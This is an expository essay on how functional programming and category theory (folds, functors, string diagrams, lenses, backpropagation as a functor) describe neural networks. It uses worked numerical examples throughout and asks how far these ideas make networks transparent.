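# Functional programming and category theory as sources of ideas for transparent machine learning

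## What are types, composition and functors, and what does transparency mean here?

Functional programming is a style in which a program is one function, made by joining smaller functions end to end. Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies this kind of joining in general. It grew out of algebraic topology and has since spread to systems theory, probability and other fields. Machine learning makes programs by adjusting numbers until they fit data. Its most successful products, neural networks, are hard to read. An engineer can print every number in a network and still not know how it arrives at its answers. Since about 2015, when the researcher Christopher Olah compared deep learning to functional programming in an essay, a small literature has used ideas from functional programming and category theory to describe networks, design them and sometimes make them easier to inspect.

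### A neural network as a chain of functions

A neural network is a chain of simple functions, called layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Take a small one that judges whether a photograph of 28 by 28 pixels shows a cat. Its input is a list of 784 brightness values. The first layer multiplies these by a table of weights and adds an offset, which gives 32 numbers. A step called relu replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer combines the 32 numbers into one and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so that people can read it as a probability. In symbols:

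f(θ, x) = σ(W₂ · relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

Here x is the photograph, σ is the squeezing function, and θ stands for the parameters, which are the 25,153 numbers in W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂. Without the relu step, the two layers would be equivalent to multiplication by a single table.

Training sets the parameters automatically. It starts from random values, feeds in labelled photographs, scores the errors with one number called the loss, L, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss for each parameter and η is the step size. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

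The survey *Category Theory in Machine Learning*, by Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson, writes an untrained model as a map f : P ⊗ A → B, which takes parameters of type P and data of type A to a prediction of type B. Training picks one value θ of type P, which gives a map f_θ : A → B. This notation separates three things that are ordinarily all called "the model": the architecture f, the training procedure that searches for θ, and the learned function f_θ.

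### Reading a program part by part

Hughes (1990), in *Why Functional Programming Matters*, gives a one-line program that adds up all the numbers in a matrix, stored as a list of rows. With the types added, it looks like this:

```
sum       :: [Int] -> Int
sum       = foldr (+) 0

summatrix :: [[Int]] -> Int
summatrix = sum . map sum
```

The lines with a double colon declare types. A type is a declared kind of data that determines which functions can accept it. `[Int]` is a list of whole numbers, and `[[Int]]` is a list of such lists. The dot is composition, which combines two functions into one by feeding the output of one into the other. `map` and `foldr` are higher-order functions, which take or return other functions. `map sum` applies `sum` to every row. `foldr` is a fold, which processes a list one element at a time while updating a running state, so `foldr (+) 0` turns [1, 2, 3]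 into 1 + (2 + (3 + 0)). Given the matrix [[1, 2], [3, 4]], `map sum` produces [3, 7] and the outer `sum` produces 10.

Every function here is also pure, meaning that its output depends only on its inputs and it changes nothing else. A reader can therefore replace `sum [1, 2]` with 3 wherever it occurs, and can test `sum` without running the rest of the program. Hughes attributes the benefit of functional programming to better "glue" for combining solutions to parts of a problem, and thinks purity by itself explains little. The ways a programmer can divide a problem depend on the glue available, and higher-order functions provide new kinds. For example, the same `foldr` can also compute a product, a length, or whether every item in a list is true.

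Types catch some mistakes before the program runs. If a programmer writes `map sum . sum`, the compiler rejects it, because `sum` expects numbers and would receive rows. But the compiler accepts `sum . map length`, which has a suitable type but counts the entries of the matrix instead of adding them. Types determine which parts fit together, but to learn what a part does, the reader still needs its definition or an accurate name.

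### Compositionality

Philosophers of language call the property that makes such reading possible compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, revised 2025) states that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Someone who knows "book", "thieves" and "steal", and the rules for combining nouns and verbs, can understand "book thieves steal" on first hearing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* explains that the principle rules out meanings that depend directly on the speaker's intentions or on what someone said earlier. Natural languages may well break this rule, and philosophers still argue over how often. Designers of programming languages can try to enforce it, for example by requiring purity, since a pure function has no access to its surroundings beyond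 its inputs.

List length shows the idea in its smallest mathematical form. Write `xs ++ ys` for two lists joined together. Then

length(xs ++ ys) = length(xs) + length(ys)

The function that counts the items in a list is a homomorphism, which means that combining inputs and then applying the function gives the same result as applying it to each input and then combining the results. Someone with a list of a million items can therefore cut it anywhere, count the items in each piece and add the counts.

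Many useful functions fail the test. Gibbons (1996), in *The Third Homomorphism Theorem*, gives the example of a function that returns the longest sorted prefix of a list, meaning the longest stretch from the start that is already in order. For both [1, 3] and [1, 3, 2], the result is [1, 3]. If [4] is joined to the end of each list, the results become [1, 3, 4] and [1, 3]. No rule for combining the results of the pieces can exist, because it would have to produce two different answers from the same inputs. Gibbons proves that a function on lists is a homomorphism exactly when replacing a piece with another that has the same result never changes the result for the whole. The logician Gottlob Frege held an artificial language for logic to much the same standard, under which replacing an expression with another that has the same reference preserves the reference of the whole.

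A system can be compositional even when the answer to a particular question about it cannot be worked out from the answers for its parts. Fong and Spivak (2018) illustrate this in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* with connections between three points. Suppose one set of cables links a to b and another links b to c. An inspector who records only whether a is connected to c will record "no" for each set alone and "yes" for both together. Fong and Spivak call this a generative effect and attribute such effects to observation, which always discards detail. An engineer who has checked each part of a machine therefore knows only what those checks tested, which may not be enough to predict how the whole machine behaves.

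For engineers, compositionality is a design principle. Squishy Computer's *Compositional components, emergent protocols* quotes the category theorist Jules Hedges, who says that people should build systems out of smaller subsystems and then reason about them "recursively on [their] structure". Hedges contrasts such systems with emergent ones, which are hard to understand, and, according to Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018), considers compositionality "extremely delicate". Writing about *Composition*, a contribution to a 1997 symposium on the subject, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport called the habit of deducing a system's properties from those of its separate processes "rather silly". He had in mind concurrent systems, in which several processes run at once. The property that two processes never use the same resource at the same time, for example, belongs to neither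 process alone.

### Categories, functors and string diagrams

Category theory generalizes composition to things that need not be functions. *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard et al., 2024), which proposes category theory as a common framework for network design, gives the standard definition. A category has collections of objects and of arrows between them. Every object A has an identity arrow id_A, and any arrows f : A → B and g : B → C have a composite g ∘ f : A → C. Composition satisfies two laws: composing with an identity changes nothing, and composition is associative, so h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f.

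The types and pure functions of the matrix program form a category, if we ignore programs that never finish. Because composition is associative, someone reading a chain of three stages can study the first two as a unit, or the last two, and reach the same whole. Arrows need not be functions between different things. For example, the quarter-turns of a square form a category with one object and four arrows, which compose by doing one turn after another.

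A functor F is a map between categories that preserves identities and composition, so F(id_A) = id_F(A) and F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). Length preserves joining in a similar way, since the length of two joined lists is the sum of their lengths. The list functor sends each type A to the type of lists of A, and each function f to `map f`, which applies f to every element. For example, doubling every number in [1, 2] and then adding one to each result gives [3, 5], as does a single pass that doubles each number and adds one.

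Recipes and networks have steps that happen side by side as well as in sequence, so chains alone can't describe them. A monoidal category adds a second way of combining, written ⊗, which places objects or arrows in parallel, and a unit object that stands for "nothing". With functions, f ⊗ g takes a pair (x, y) to the pair (f(x), g(y)). Fong and Spivak illustrate this with a lemon meringue pie, in the simple case where the only question is whether some ingredients can be turned into others. Five boxes (separate egg, make lemon filling, make meringue, fill crust, add meringue) sit inside a larger box, connected by wires for egg white, yolk and other ingredients. If a cook can carry out each inner step, the picture amounts to a proof that the cook can make the pie.

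Such a picture is a string diagram, a formal drawing in which wires are types and boxes are processes. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) gives the rules for combining boxes. Any two boxes can be placed in parallel, but they can be placed in sequence only if the outputs of the first match the inputs of the second. Engineers have long drawn circuits and neural networks as graphs, but Piedeleu and Zanasi complain that people usually treat those drawings as indivisible wholes, with no theory of how to take them apart and put them together. A string diagram is itself syntax, so one can prove things about it piece by piece, as with a program. It can also be more explicit than a formula. The expression f(g(x), g(x), y) doesn't specify whether g runs twice or runs once with its result copied, which matters when g takes a lot of computation. In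 the diagram, the wire splits before g if g runs twice, and after g if it runs once.

A string diagram by itself shows only how boxes are connected. A functor gives it meaning by assigning an actual process to each box and extending that assignment to everything the boxes can form. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) describes AI models this way, with the string diagram as the structure, or syntax, and the functor supplying the semantics. For a neural network, the functor gives each wire a number of dimensions and each box a concrete function.

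### What can be transparent

The cat network's architecture can be written in one line: 784 numbers to 32, negative values set to zero, then 32 numbers to one. Its training procedure is nearly as short, apart from the photographs. Someone who knows both completely may still not know what the 25,153 trained parameters compute. The same architecture and update rule, trained on medical scans, would produce a tumour detector. Conversely, if the trained weights only measured average brightness, a patient reader could discover that without knowing how they were trained. An idea that makes the architecture or the training procedure transparent may therefore leave the learned function as opaque as before.

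The best-known account of transparency in machine learning, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), divides the subject differently. It separates transparency from after-the-fact explanations, which may be useful without revealing how a model works, and describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training. Training a linear model provably settles on a unique solution, whereas Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep networks.

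Simulating the cat network by hand takes 25,120 multiplications. At ten seconds each, that is about seventy hours of work, and it produces one number with no explanation. Ideas about composition do little for this kind of transparency, but they bear on decomposability. Lipton warns that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. So even in a model that people commonly call interpretable, what a part means can depend on the other parts, which compositionality forbids. The family a model belongs to does not determine how transparent it is either, since a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact network.

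Lipton's terms are still in use, but the meaning of one has changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models under the same three headings but defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematical process from input to output. This definition covers the finished model, not its training. Read literally, it would count any network with published weights as algorithmically transparent.

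### The central argument

The case for borrowing from functional programming and category theory comes down to a short inference:

1. Typed composition makes ordinary software inspectable.
2. A neural network is a composition of typed functions.
3. So typed composition can make neural networks inspectable.

Few people dispute that networks are compositions of typed functions. Gavranović and colleagues point out that software libraries already benefit from treating networks as pure functions, because they can check that the sizes of tables match and derive the calculations for training automatically. But types and composition only partly explain why `sum . map sum` is easy to inspect. It also helps that anyone can state what `sum` does. If we replace `sum` with an unnamed function of the same type that contains 25,153 unexplained constants, the program still composes, but the reader can see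 only where the numbers go, not why.

The inference therefore also requires the parts themselves to be intelligible. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can represent a neural network whose individual neurons mean nothing to us, so any interpretation must be added to the formal structure. Philosophers met the same difficulty in the debate over connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that debate tends to be about whether thought has meaningful constituents at all. If it has none, the question of compositionality does not arise.

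Shiebler and colleagues seem to take the opposite view. They write that the components of complex models are mathematically well developed, but that people understand their combinations poorly. Both views can be true, because people thoroughly understand the mathematics of multiplying by a table of weights but usually don't know what a particular table does after training.

Layers may also be the wrong parts to look at. The blog post *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (2016) quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who held that dividing a system along the steps of a flowchart is almost always a mistake. For Parnas, a good module hides one difficult design decision from all the others, and such decisions rarely line up with stages of processing. Layers are stages of processing, so if a trained network has parts whose jobs can be stated, those parts may lie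 across several layers or share one, and the types of the layers would not show this.

Typed composition makes a network inspectable only to the extent that each part does something a person can describe, and does the same thing whatever parts surround it. Programmers write such parts directly. In a neural network, either the designers must build in these roles through the architecture or training, or someone must find them afterwards in the weights.

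## In what sense is a neural network a functional program?

In *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming* (2015), Christopher Olah proposed that deep learning studies a connection between optimization and functional programming. In Olah's account, the representations that pass between layers correspond to types. Weight tying, which means using the same learned numbers in several places in a network, corresponds to writing a function once and calling it many times. Common architectures correspond to higher-order functions, which take a small learned function and apply it across a list, an image or a tree. Olah called the idea extremely speculative and the argument mainly aesthetic, and aimed to show only that the idea is natural and plausible, not that it is true.

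Weight tying is the easiest of these to illustrate with numbers. Suppose the cat network needs to detect a short vertical edge anywhere in the photograph. An ordinary layer has separate weights for every position, so it has to learn to detect the edge separately at each one. A convolutional layer learns one function of a 3-by-3 patch and applies it to all 676 patches of the image. That function has ten parameters (nine weights and an offset), while an ordinary layer with the same inputs and outputs would have 530,660.

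The designer chooses where to apply the small function, and training determines what it does. Olah matched the usual patterns of application to functions that Haskell programmers already had names for:

| Architecture | How it applies its learned function | Higher-order function |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding recurrent network | reads a sequence and returns one final state | fold |
| Generating recurrent network | starts from a state and produces a sequence | unfold |
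| General recurrent network | reads a sequence and returns an output at every step | accumulating map |
| Convolutional network | applies one function to every window of the input | windowed map |
| Tree network | combines the results for the branches at each node, up to the root | catamorphism |

An unfold does the reverse of a fold, building a list from a starting value. A catamorphism generalizes a fold to data other than lists, such as trees. For example, a tree network might process the sentence "the cat sat" by combining "the" with "cat", then the result with "sat", using the same learned function both times.

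### A recurrent network worked by hand

Here is the smallest useful example of the first row. The state is a single number, and the step function halves the old state and adds the new input:

```
step :: Double -> Double -> Double
step s x = 0.5 * s + x

foldl step 0 [1, 0, 1]
```

`foldl` is a fold that starts from the left end of the list. With start state 0 it proceeds as follows:

| Input x | Old state s | New state 0.5s + x |
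|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The result is 1.25. Order matters because older inputs fade. The list [1, 1, 0] contains the same numbers but gives 0.75. In a practical recurrent network, the state is a list of numbers, and a typical step is s′ = σ(W_s s + W_x x + b), where training sets the tables W_s and W_x and the offset b. Training does not change the fold around the step. If training changed the 0.5 in the example to 0.9, the three states would be 1, 0.9 and 1.81, but the line with `foldl` would stay the same.

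This correspondence now appears in ordinary software documentation. The source code of Axon, a neural-network library for Elixir, describes running a recurrent network over a sequence as equivalent to a scan, a fold that keeps the intermediate results.

The fold also helps explain some recent architectures. A plain fold is slow on parallel hardware because each step needs the result of the one before. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* (Yau, Gupta and Engelmayer, 2025) characterizes state space models, the family that includes the language-model architecture Mamba, as avoiding this delay. A computer can combine their updates in any grouping because the combining operation is associative.

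The toy step has this property. The pair (a, b) stands for the instruction "multiply the state by a, then add b". Following (a, b) with (c, d) is the same as the single instruction (ca, cb + d). The inputs 1, 0, 1 become (0.5, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). Merging the first two gives (0.25, 0.5), and merging that with the third gives (0.125, 1.25). Merging the last two first gives (0.25, 1), and merging the first with that also gives (0.125, 1.25). Applied to the start state 0, this instruction gives 1.25 again. So one processor can handle the first half of a long list while another handles the second half.

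The state alone is not enough for this. The empty list and [0] both leave the state at 0, but a following input of 1 changes it to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. In Gibbons's terms, the pair is a homomorphism on lists, but the final state alone is not. The classical recurrent step does not allow the shortcut, because two steps that apply the squashing function σ cannot generally be merged into one.

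### Programs built on the correspondence

The programmer Justin Le turned Olah's table into working Haskell. Le's *A Purely Functional Typed Approach to Trainable Models (Part 1)* gives a model the type `p -> a -> b`, where `p` stands for the parameters. Part 2 of Le's series adds a state of type `s` and gives the function that runs a model over a whole list this type:

```
unroll :: ModelS p s a b -> ModelS p s [a] [b]
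```

`unroll` turns the inputs and outputs into lists but doesn't change `p`. The network for a list of any length therefore has the same parameters as a single step, and a reader can see the weight tying in the type. Le shows that `unroll` is Haskell's accumulating map, that keeping only the last output turns it into a left fold, and that feeding a model its own outputs is an unfold. In Part 3, Le derives a recurrent layer from an ordinary one with a higher-order function that feeds the output back in. A second higher-order function, which supplies the last few inputs, turns the same layer into the autoregressive model that statisticians use for forecasting.

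Le then trained two models to continue a sine wave that repeats every 25 steps. One was a recurrent network with 30 hidden units, which comes to 991 parameters. It followed the wave reasonably well, with a slightly wrong period. The other was an autoregressive model with three parameters, and training produced

y_t = 1.9372 y_{t−1} − y_{t−2}

Its plot was indistinguishable from the true wave because every sine wave satisfies y_t = 2cos(ω) y_{t−1} − y_{t−2}, where ω is the angle it advances per step. For a period of 25 steps, 2cos(ω) is 1.9372. The learned function is this known trigonometric identity, so a reader can check it. Le unrolled both models with the same function and trained them with the same procedure, yet one result is a textbook formula and the other is a table of 991 numbers. Since both models share the functional form, it does not account for the difference.

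Le insists that layers are functions and that treating them as data is needlessly restrictive. Nguyen and Wu (2022), in *Folding over Neural Networks*, take the opposite course and represent the network itself as a recursive data type:

```
data Layer k = InputLayer | DenseLayer Weights Biases k
```

The `k` holds the previous layer, so a network is a nest of layers, much as a list is a nest of elements. This representation is useful because a program can take a data structure apart and interpret it in several ways, whereas it can only run a Haskell function. Nguyen and Wu write one small rule for running a single layer, and a catamorphism, which is a general-purpose fold, extends the rule to the whole network. They write backpropagation, the pass that sends errors back through the layers and corrects the weights, as an unfold that rebuilds the network from the output end. One training update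 is a fold followed by an unfold. They then merge the two into a single fold, and a further fold over the examples trains the network.

Olah's fold runs over the inputs, while this one runs over the layers. A recurrent network with several layers needs both, and Nguyen and Wu write theirs as a fold whose step is another fold. They tested the approach on three small problems: a sine function, 7-by-7 images of the letters X and O, and the next character in a strand of DNA. The error fell in each, though less clearly for the DNA, and they leave open how much the generality slows the program. These experiments show that a complete training program can fit this form, but they don't examine what the trained weights compute.

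Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues (2018), in *HOUDINI*, went further and let a computer write the functional program. Their system searches through typed combinations of map, fold, convolution and small neural networks, and trains each candidate by gradient descent. Types make the search feasible. For one counting task, there were 6,474,938 candidate programs of size six without type checking and 175 with it. Asked to add up a list of images of digits, the system found this program, slightly simplified here:

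```
fold nn_ss_3 0 . map (nn_ss_4 . lib.nn_ss_2)
```

The program has nearly the shape of `sum . map sum`. A reader can tell that it processes each image separately and then accumulates the results, and that it reuses `lib.nn_ss_2` from an earlier task of classifying digits. It had much lower error than conventional networks, which Valkov and colleagues attributed to its having fewer parameters. But the three names are serial numbers, so a reader has to examine the networks behind them to learn what they stand for.

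### Where transformers fit

The transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, came after Olah's essay and does not fit into any single row of the table. It receives a list of vectors, one for each piece of text, and returns a list of the same length. Each of its layers has two parts. One applies the same small network to every position, which is a map. The other, attention, lets positions exchange information. It computes three vectors for each position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with the keys of other positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer does not pass a running state along the text.

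The Cybercat Institute's blog post *Generalized Transformers from Applicative Functors* (2025) writes all of this in Haskell, but folds over the list of layers instead, applying each in turn. It then considers what structure attention requires of the list of vectors. A monad, which is a functor that can also flatten a structure of structures into one, is a poor fit. The list monad combines [1, 2] with [1, 2] into four pairs, matching every element of one list with every element of the other, whereas a dot product needs only two pairs, first with first and second with second. Fixed-length vectors don't flatten well, because a vector of N vectors, each of length N, has N² entries, and fitting them into N places would discard all but N.

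Attention needs only an applicative functor, which is a functor with two further operations:

```
pure :: a -> f a
pair :: f a -> f b -> f (a, b)
```

`pure` fills a structure with copies of one value, and `pair` matches up two structures. These two operations are enough to define attention when combined with multiplication, a normalization step that produces the weights, and a way to collapse a structure into a single value (for vectors, a sum). Other structures can then replace vectors. With functions of a real number, the sums become integrals. The Cybercat Institute built a small model of this kind, Funcformer, and apparently succeeded in training it to solve Poisson's equation from physics. With trees, `pair` expands both trees until their shapes match, so the model can change the values at the leaves but cannot discover the tree structure in unstructured data. According to the post,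 going beyond toy scale would take serious engineering, and the generalized models have no obvious advantage over the normal transformer.

The functional description of a transformer contributes less to transparency than that of a recurrent network. A recurrent network is a fold, so earlier inputs can affect later results only through the state. A transformer's wiring allows many routes between positions, and the learned query and key tables determine how much each route counts for each input. Tracing where the information went therefore requires looking at the weights.

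### Types that nobody declares

Olah's comparison between representations and types is the weakest of the three. Programmers declare types and compilers enforce them, but the only declared type between the two layers of the cat network is a list of 32 numbers. Training determines what the seventh number, for example, represents by adjusting both layers to lower the same loss, and nobody writes that meaning down.

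Suppose an engineer trains the cat network twice, from different random starting values, and joins the first layer of one to the last layer of the other. The compiler accepts the result because the sizes match, but the combined network will almost certainly be useless. Even if both networks had learned the same 32 features, the features would probably be in different orders, since there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. Olah's point still holds in a weaker form, in that a layer works only on data in the representation it was trained to use. But a mismatch raises the loss without producing an error message that locates the fault.

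The digit-summing program has the same gap. The networks inside `map` could encode each digit as twice its value, and `nn_ss_3` could halve each one before adding it. The total would be right, the types would match, and neither part would do the job that the shape of the program suggests. Even hand-written code can slip through. In the Cybercat Institute's first, simplified listing, self-attention uses the query table twice and never touches the key table. The two tables have the same type, so a type checker has no grounds to object. (The general version later in the post is correct.)

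The comparison between architectures and higher-order functions has held up better. In the thesis *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, Gavranović (2024) believes that Olah's claims can be substantiated for encoding, decoding and tree networks, but lists the formal link between weight tying and higher-order functions as an open question. According to the survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), Gavranović and colleagues have since derived such networks from the algebra of lists and trees.

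The correspondence explains how data flows through a network and where the network shares its weights. If a recurrent network is a fold, then two histories that lead to the same state have the same effect on everything it computes afterwards, whatever its weights. No output can depend on a later input. The same parameters can process a list of ten items or ten thousand, although nothing guarantees good answers on the longer one. An engineer can rely on these facts before training starts. But the fold leaves out what the step function has learned. In the toy network, a reader can see that 0.5 means "forget half of the past". Le's recurrent network has 900 such numbers linking its old state to its new one, and the fold does not show what information they retain.

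In 2022, Olah described the relationship differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. In this analogy, `foldl` is part of the virtual machine, and anyone who wants to read the program has to start from the weights.

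## What does category theory say about how networks are trained?

Training produces the weights that Olah compared to a compiled program, so explaining how layers join covers only part of the subject. Two layers can run in sequence if their types match, but it is less obvious that their training procedures can also be joined.

Take two layers with one weight each, so that the whole network computes

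y = w₂(w₁x)

With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, an input of 2 becomes 6 after the first layer and 3 after the second. Suppose the training data give 5 as the right answer. An engineer with a separate training procedure for each layer can train the second layer immediately, since its input was 6 and its target is 5. But the data contain no target for the first layer's output. If the engineer used 5 there too, the procedure would lower w₁, because 6 is above 5. But w₁ should rise, because the network's final output of 3 is too low.

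### Learners and requests

Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, supplied the missing target with an extra function. They define a learner from A to B as four things:

- a set P of possible parameters;
- an implementation function I : P × A → B, which computes the output;
- an update function U : P × A × B → P, which takes a training pair and returns a new parameter;
- a request function r : P × A × B → A, which takes the same pair and returns an input that would have suited the target better.

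For a layer that multiplies by w, trained on half the squared error with step size η, an input x and a target t give

U = w − ηx(wx − t)  and  r = x − w(wx − t)

The second layer's request is therefore 6 − 0.5(3 − 5) = 7, which becomes the first layer's target. An input of 7 would have given 3.5, which is closer to 5. At η = 0.01, the first weight moves to 3 − 0.01 · 2 · (6 − 7) = 3.02, and the second to 0.5 − 0.01 · 6 · (3 − 5) = 0.62.

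Fong and colleagues compose two learners by pairing their parameters and using the later learner's request as the earlier learner's target. With this rule, learners are the arrows of a category called Learn, whose objects are sets. A second category, Para, has lists of numbers as its objects and differentiable functions with parameters as its arrows. The paper's main theorem is that gradient descent, for a fixed step size and a suitable error function, is a functor from Para to Learn.

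In the example, two methods therefore give the same new weights. The first is to multiply out the network to y = w₂w₁x and differentiate the loss of the whole. The slopes are (3 − 5) · 0.5 · 2 = −2 for w₁ and (3 − 5) · 3 · 2 = −12 for w₂, so the new weights are 3.02 and 0.62. The second is to turn each layer into a learner separately and let the requests connect them, as above. The functor also preserves parallel composition, so the parts need not be layers. An engineer can cut a network along any wires and replace one part without redoing the calculus for the others.

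The theorem requires an error function whose derivative can be inverted to recover a target. This is because a request has to be a value of the same kind as the layer's input, whereas calculus produces a slope. In the example, the slope of the loss with respect to the middle number, 6, is −1. The request is the target v that would have given that slope, so 6 − v = −1 and v = 7. Cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers, doesn't quite qualify, because its derivative is undefined at 0 and 1.

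*Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) also identifies a smaller fault. Para treats two parametrized functions as the same arrow if rewriting the parameters turns one into the other, but gradient descent can update the two differently. If we write w₁ as 2v, the function is unchanged and v starts at 1.5. The slope for v is −4, so v moves to 1.54 and w₁ to 3.08 instead of 3.02.

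### Model, loss and optimizer as lenses

Cruttwell and colleagues repaired both problems by sending the slope itself backward, with no conversion into a request, and by keeping track of changes of parameter explicitly. Their basic unit is the lens, a pair of functions:

f : A → B  and  f* : A × B′ → A′

The forward function f computes an output from an input. The backward function f* takes the original input and a correction to the output, and returns a correction to the input. The primes mark types of corrections, which in training are gradients, or slopes, of the loss. A parametric lens also has parameters P, and its backward function returns a correction for them too. For the layer that multiplies its input x by a weight w, the forward function returns wx, and the backward function turns a correction c to the output into xc for the weight and wc for the input.

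Nobody has to write the layers' backward functions by hand. An operation R, called the reverse derivative, sends each differentiable function to the lens made of that function and its derivative. Because R is a functor, the backward pass of a composite is the reverse derivative of its forward pass, as *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* states.

The loss is also a parametric lens, with the correct answer in the place of the parameter. The optimizer, which is the rule for changing the weights, is a lens attached to the parameters. Its forward function hands the current weights to the network, and its backward function takes weights and gradients and returns new weights. One training step then consists of running a single composite lens:

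| Lens | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | supplies w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5 | 3 − 0.01 · (−2) = 3.02 and 0.5 − 0.01 · (−12) = 0.62 |
| First layer | 3 · 2 = 6 | from −1: 2 · (−1) = −2 for w₁, and 3 · (−1) = −3 for x |
| Second layer | 0.5 · 6 = 3 | from −2: 6 · (−2) = −12 for w₂, and 0.5 · (−2) = −1 for the first layer |
| Loss, with answer 5 | ½(3 − 5)² = 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 for the second layer |

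The forward column runs from top to bottom and the backward column from bottom to top. With the new weights, the output for x = 2 is 0.62 · 3.02 · 2, or about 3.74, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.79. Cruttwell and colleagues instead put the learning rate in a separate lens after the loss, which sends −0.01 back down the chain. The gradients are then already scaled when they reach the optimizer, which adds them to the weights. The result is the same because each layer's backward function is linear in the correction.

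Ordinary training discards one number in the table, the −3 for x. If we attach the optimizer to the input instead of the weights, x moves from 2 to 2.03 and the output rises to 3.045. Applied to an image classifier, this technique is called deep dreaming. It can gradually change a picture of a landscape until it contains something the network responds to as a cat. Here the formalism does bear on the learned function, because the resulting picture shows something about what the weights detect, though not how they detect it.

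The same construction also covers other optimizers and parameters that are not real numbers. An optimizer with momentum, for example, also keeps a record of earlier changes. In a variant called Nesterov momentum, the forward function of the lens supplies the network with weights shifted along that record instead of the current weights. Programmers usually write special code for this, but here the rule for composing lenses handles it. In Boolean circuits the parameters are bits and addition is exclusive-or, so the only possible change to a parameter is to flip it. Gavranović's thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, notes that generative adversarial networks, in which one part lowers a loss that another part raises, therefore cannot be modelled with bits, because the updates for raising and lowering the loss are the same.

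Cruttwell and colleagues also wrote a small Python library in which `>>` composes lenses:

```
dense(a, n, activation) >> dense(n, b, activation)
```

This line defines both a network with one hidden layer and its backward pass. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network built this way was about as accurate as the same model in Keras, a mainstream library. The programmer Bartosz Milewski built a working multi-layer network from parametric lenses in Haskell, and *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024) extends the theory to a range of architectures. These programs show that the description is complete enough to run, but not that engineers need it. The Cybercat Institute acknowledges in a 2025 post that diagrams of architectures and backpropagation are of little practical help, since existing tools already make those parts of the job easy.

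### Why the backward pass needs the forward values

The second layer needed its stored input, 6, to compute −12. In *The Simple Essence of Automatic Differentiation*, Elliott (2018) traces this to a failure of compositionality. The functions x + 1 and x + 2 both have derivative 1 everywhere, but if each is followed by squaring, the derivatives at x = 3 are 8 and 10. So no rule can produce the derivative of a composite from the derivatives of its parts alone, for the same reason that Gibbons's sorted prefixes could not be combined.

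Elliott restores compositionality by keeping the value and the derivative together:

D⁺f(a) = (f(a), Df(a))

The pairs for f and g are enough to build the pair for g ∘ f. Elliott then writes the requirement that D⁺ be a functor as an equation and solves it to get the program. If the derivatives of the basic operations, such as multiplication and sine, are right, the derivative of anything built from them is right too. The usual implementations at the time recorded each operation on a "tape" or in a graph and then worked through the record in reverse. Elliott's implementation uses neither a tape nor a graph, and converts ordinary Haskell functions through a compiler plugin.

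Working backward can reduce the arithmetic needed to compute a derivative. The derivative of a chain of functions is a product of tables, and because multiplying tables is associative, the grouping affects the number of multiplications but not the answer. In the cat network, leaving aside the final squeezing step, the slope of the output for each pixel is a 1-by-32 table times a 32-by-32 table times a 32-by-784 table. Starting from the output end takes 26,112 multiplications, and starting from the input end takes 827,904. Shiebler and colleagues point out that, in Elliott's construction, reverse-mode and forward-mode differentiation differ only in this grouping.

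Later work has extended such proofs to larger languages. The computer scientist Matthijs Vákár co-wrote an account that covers functions as values and recursive data such as lists. Vákár also co-wrote a paper proving reverse-mode differentiation correct for a class of programs that make random choices among finitely many options.

### What the proofs leave open

All of these results concern single steps. They guarantee that the gradients are the true slopes of the loss, however the engineer assembled the network, but not that a step will reduce the loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same gradients move the weights to 3.2 and 1.7. The output jumps to 10.88 and the loss rises from 2 to about 17.3, although every lens worked correctly. Fong and colleagues say that their definition doesn't require a learner to improve, let alone converge. The results therefore fall short of Lipton's algorithmic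 transparency, which concerned guarantees about where training ends up.

Calling everything a lens also hides a difference in where the backward functions come from. Those of the model and the loss are derivatives, so they are determined by the forward functions. The learning rate's backward function is whatever number the engineer picks. If it were a derivative, it would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. In *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, Gavranović calls this part of the formulation unsatisfactory and suggests that a better theory of repeated training steps may resolve the problem.

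Cruttwell and colleagues present their work partly as a response to calls for more transparent machine learning, and it does make the training procedure more transparent. A reader can replace the loss or the optimizer, know exactly which calculations change, and prove that the rest still compute the right gradients.

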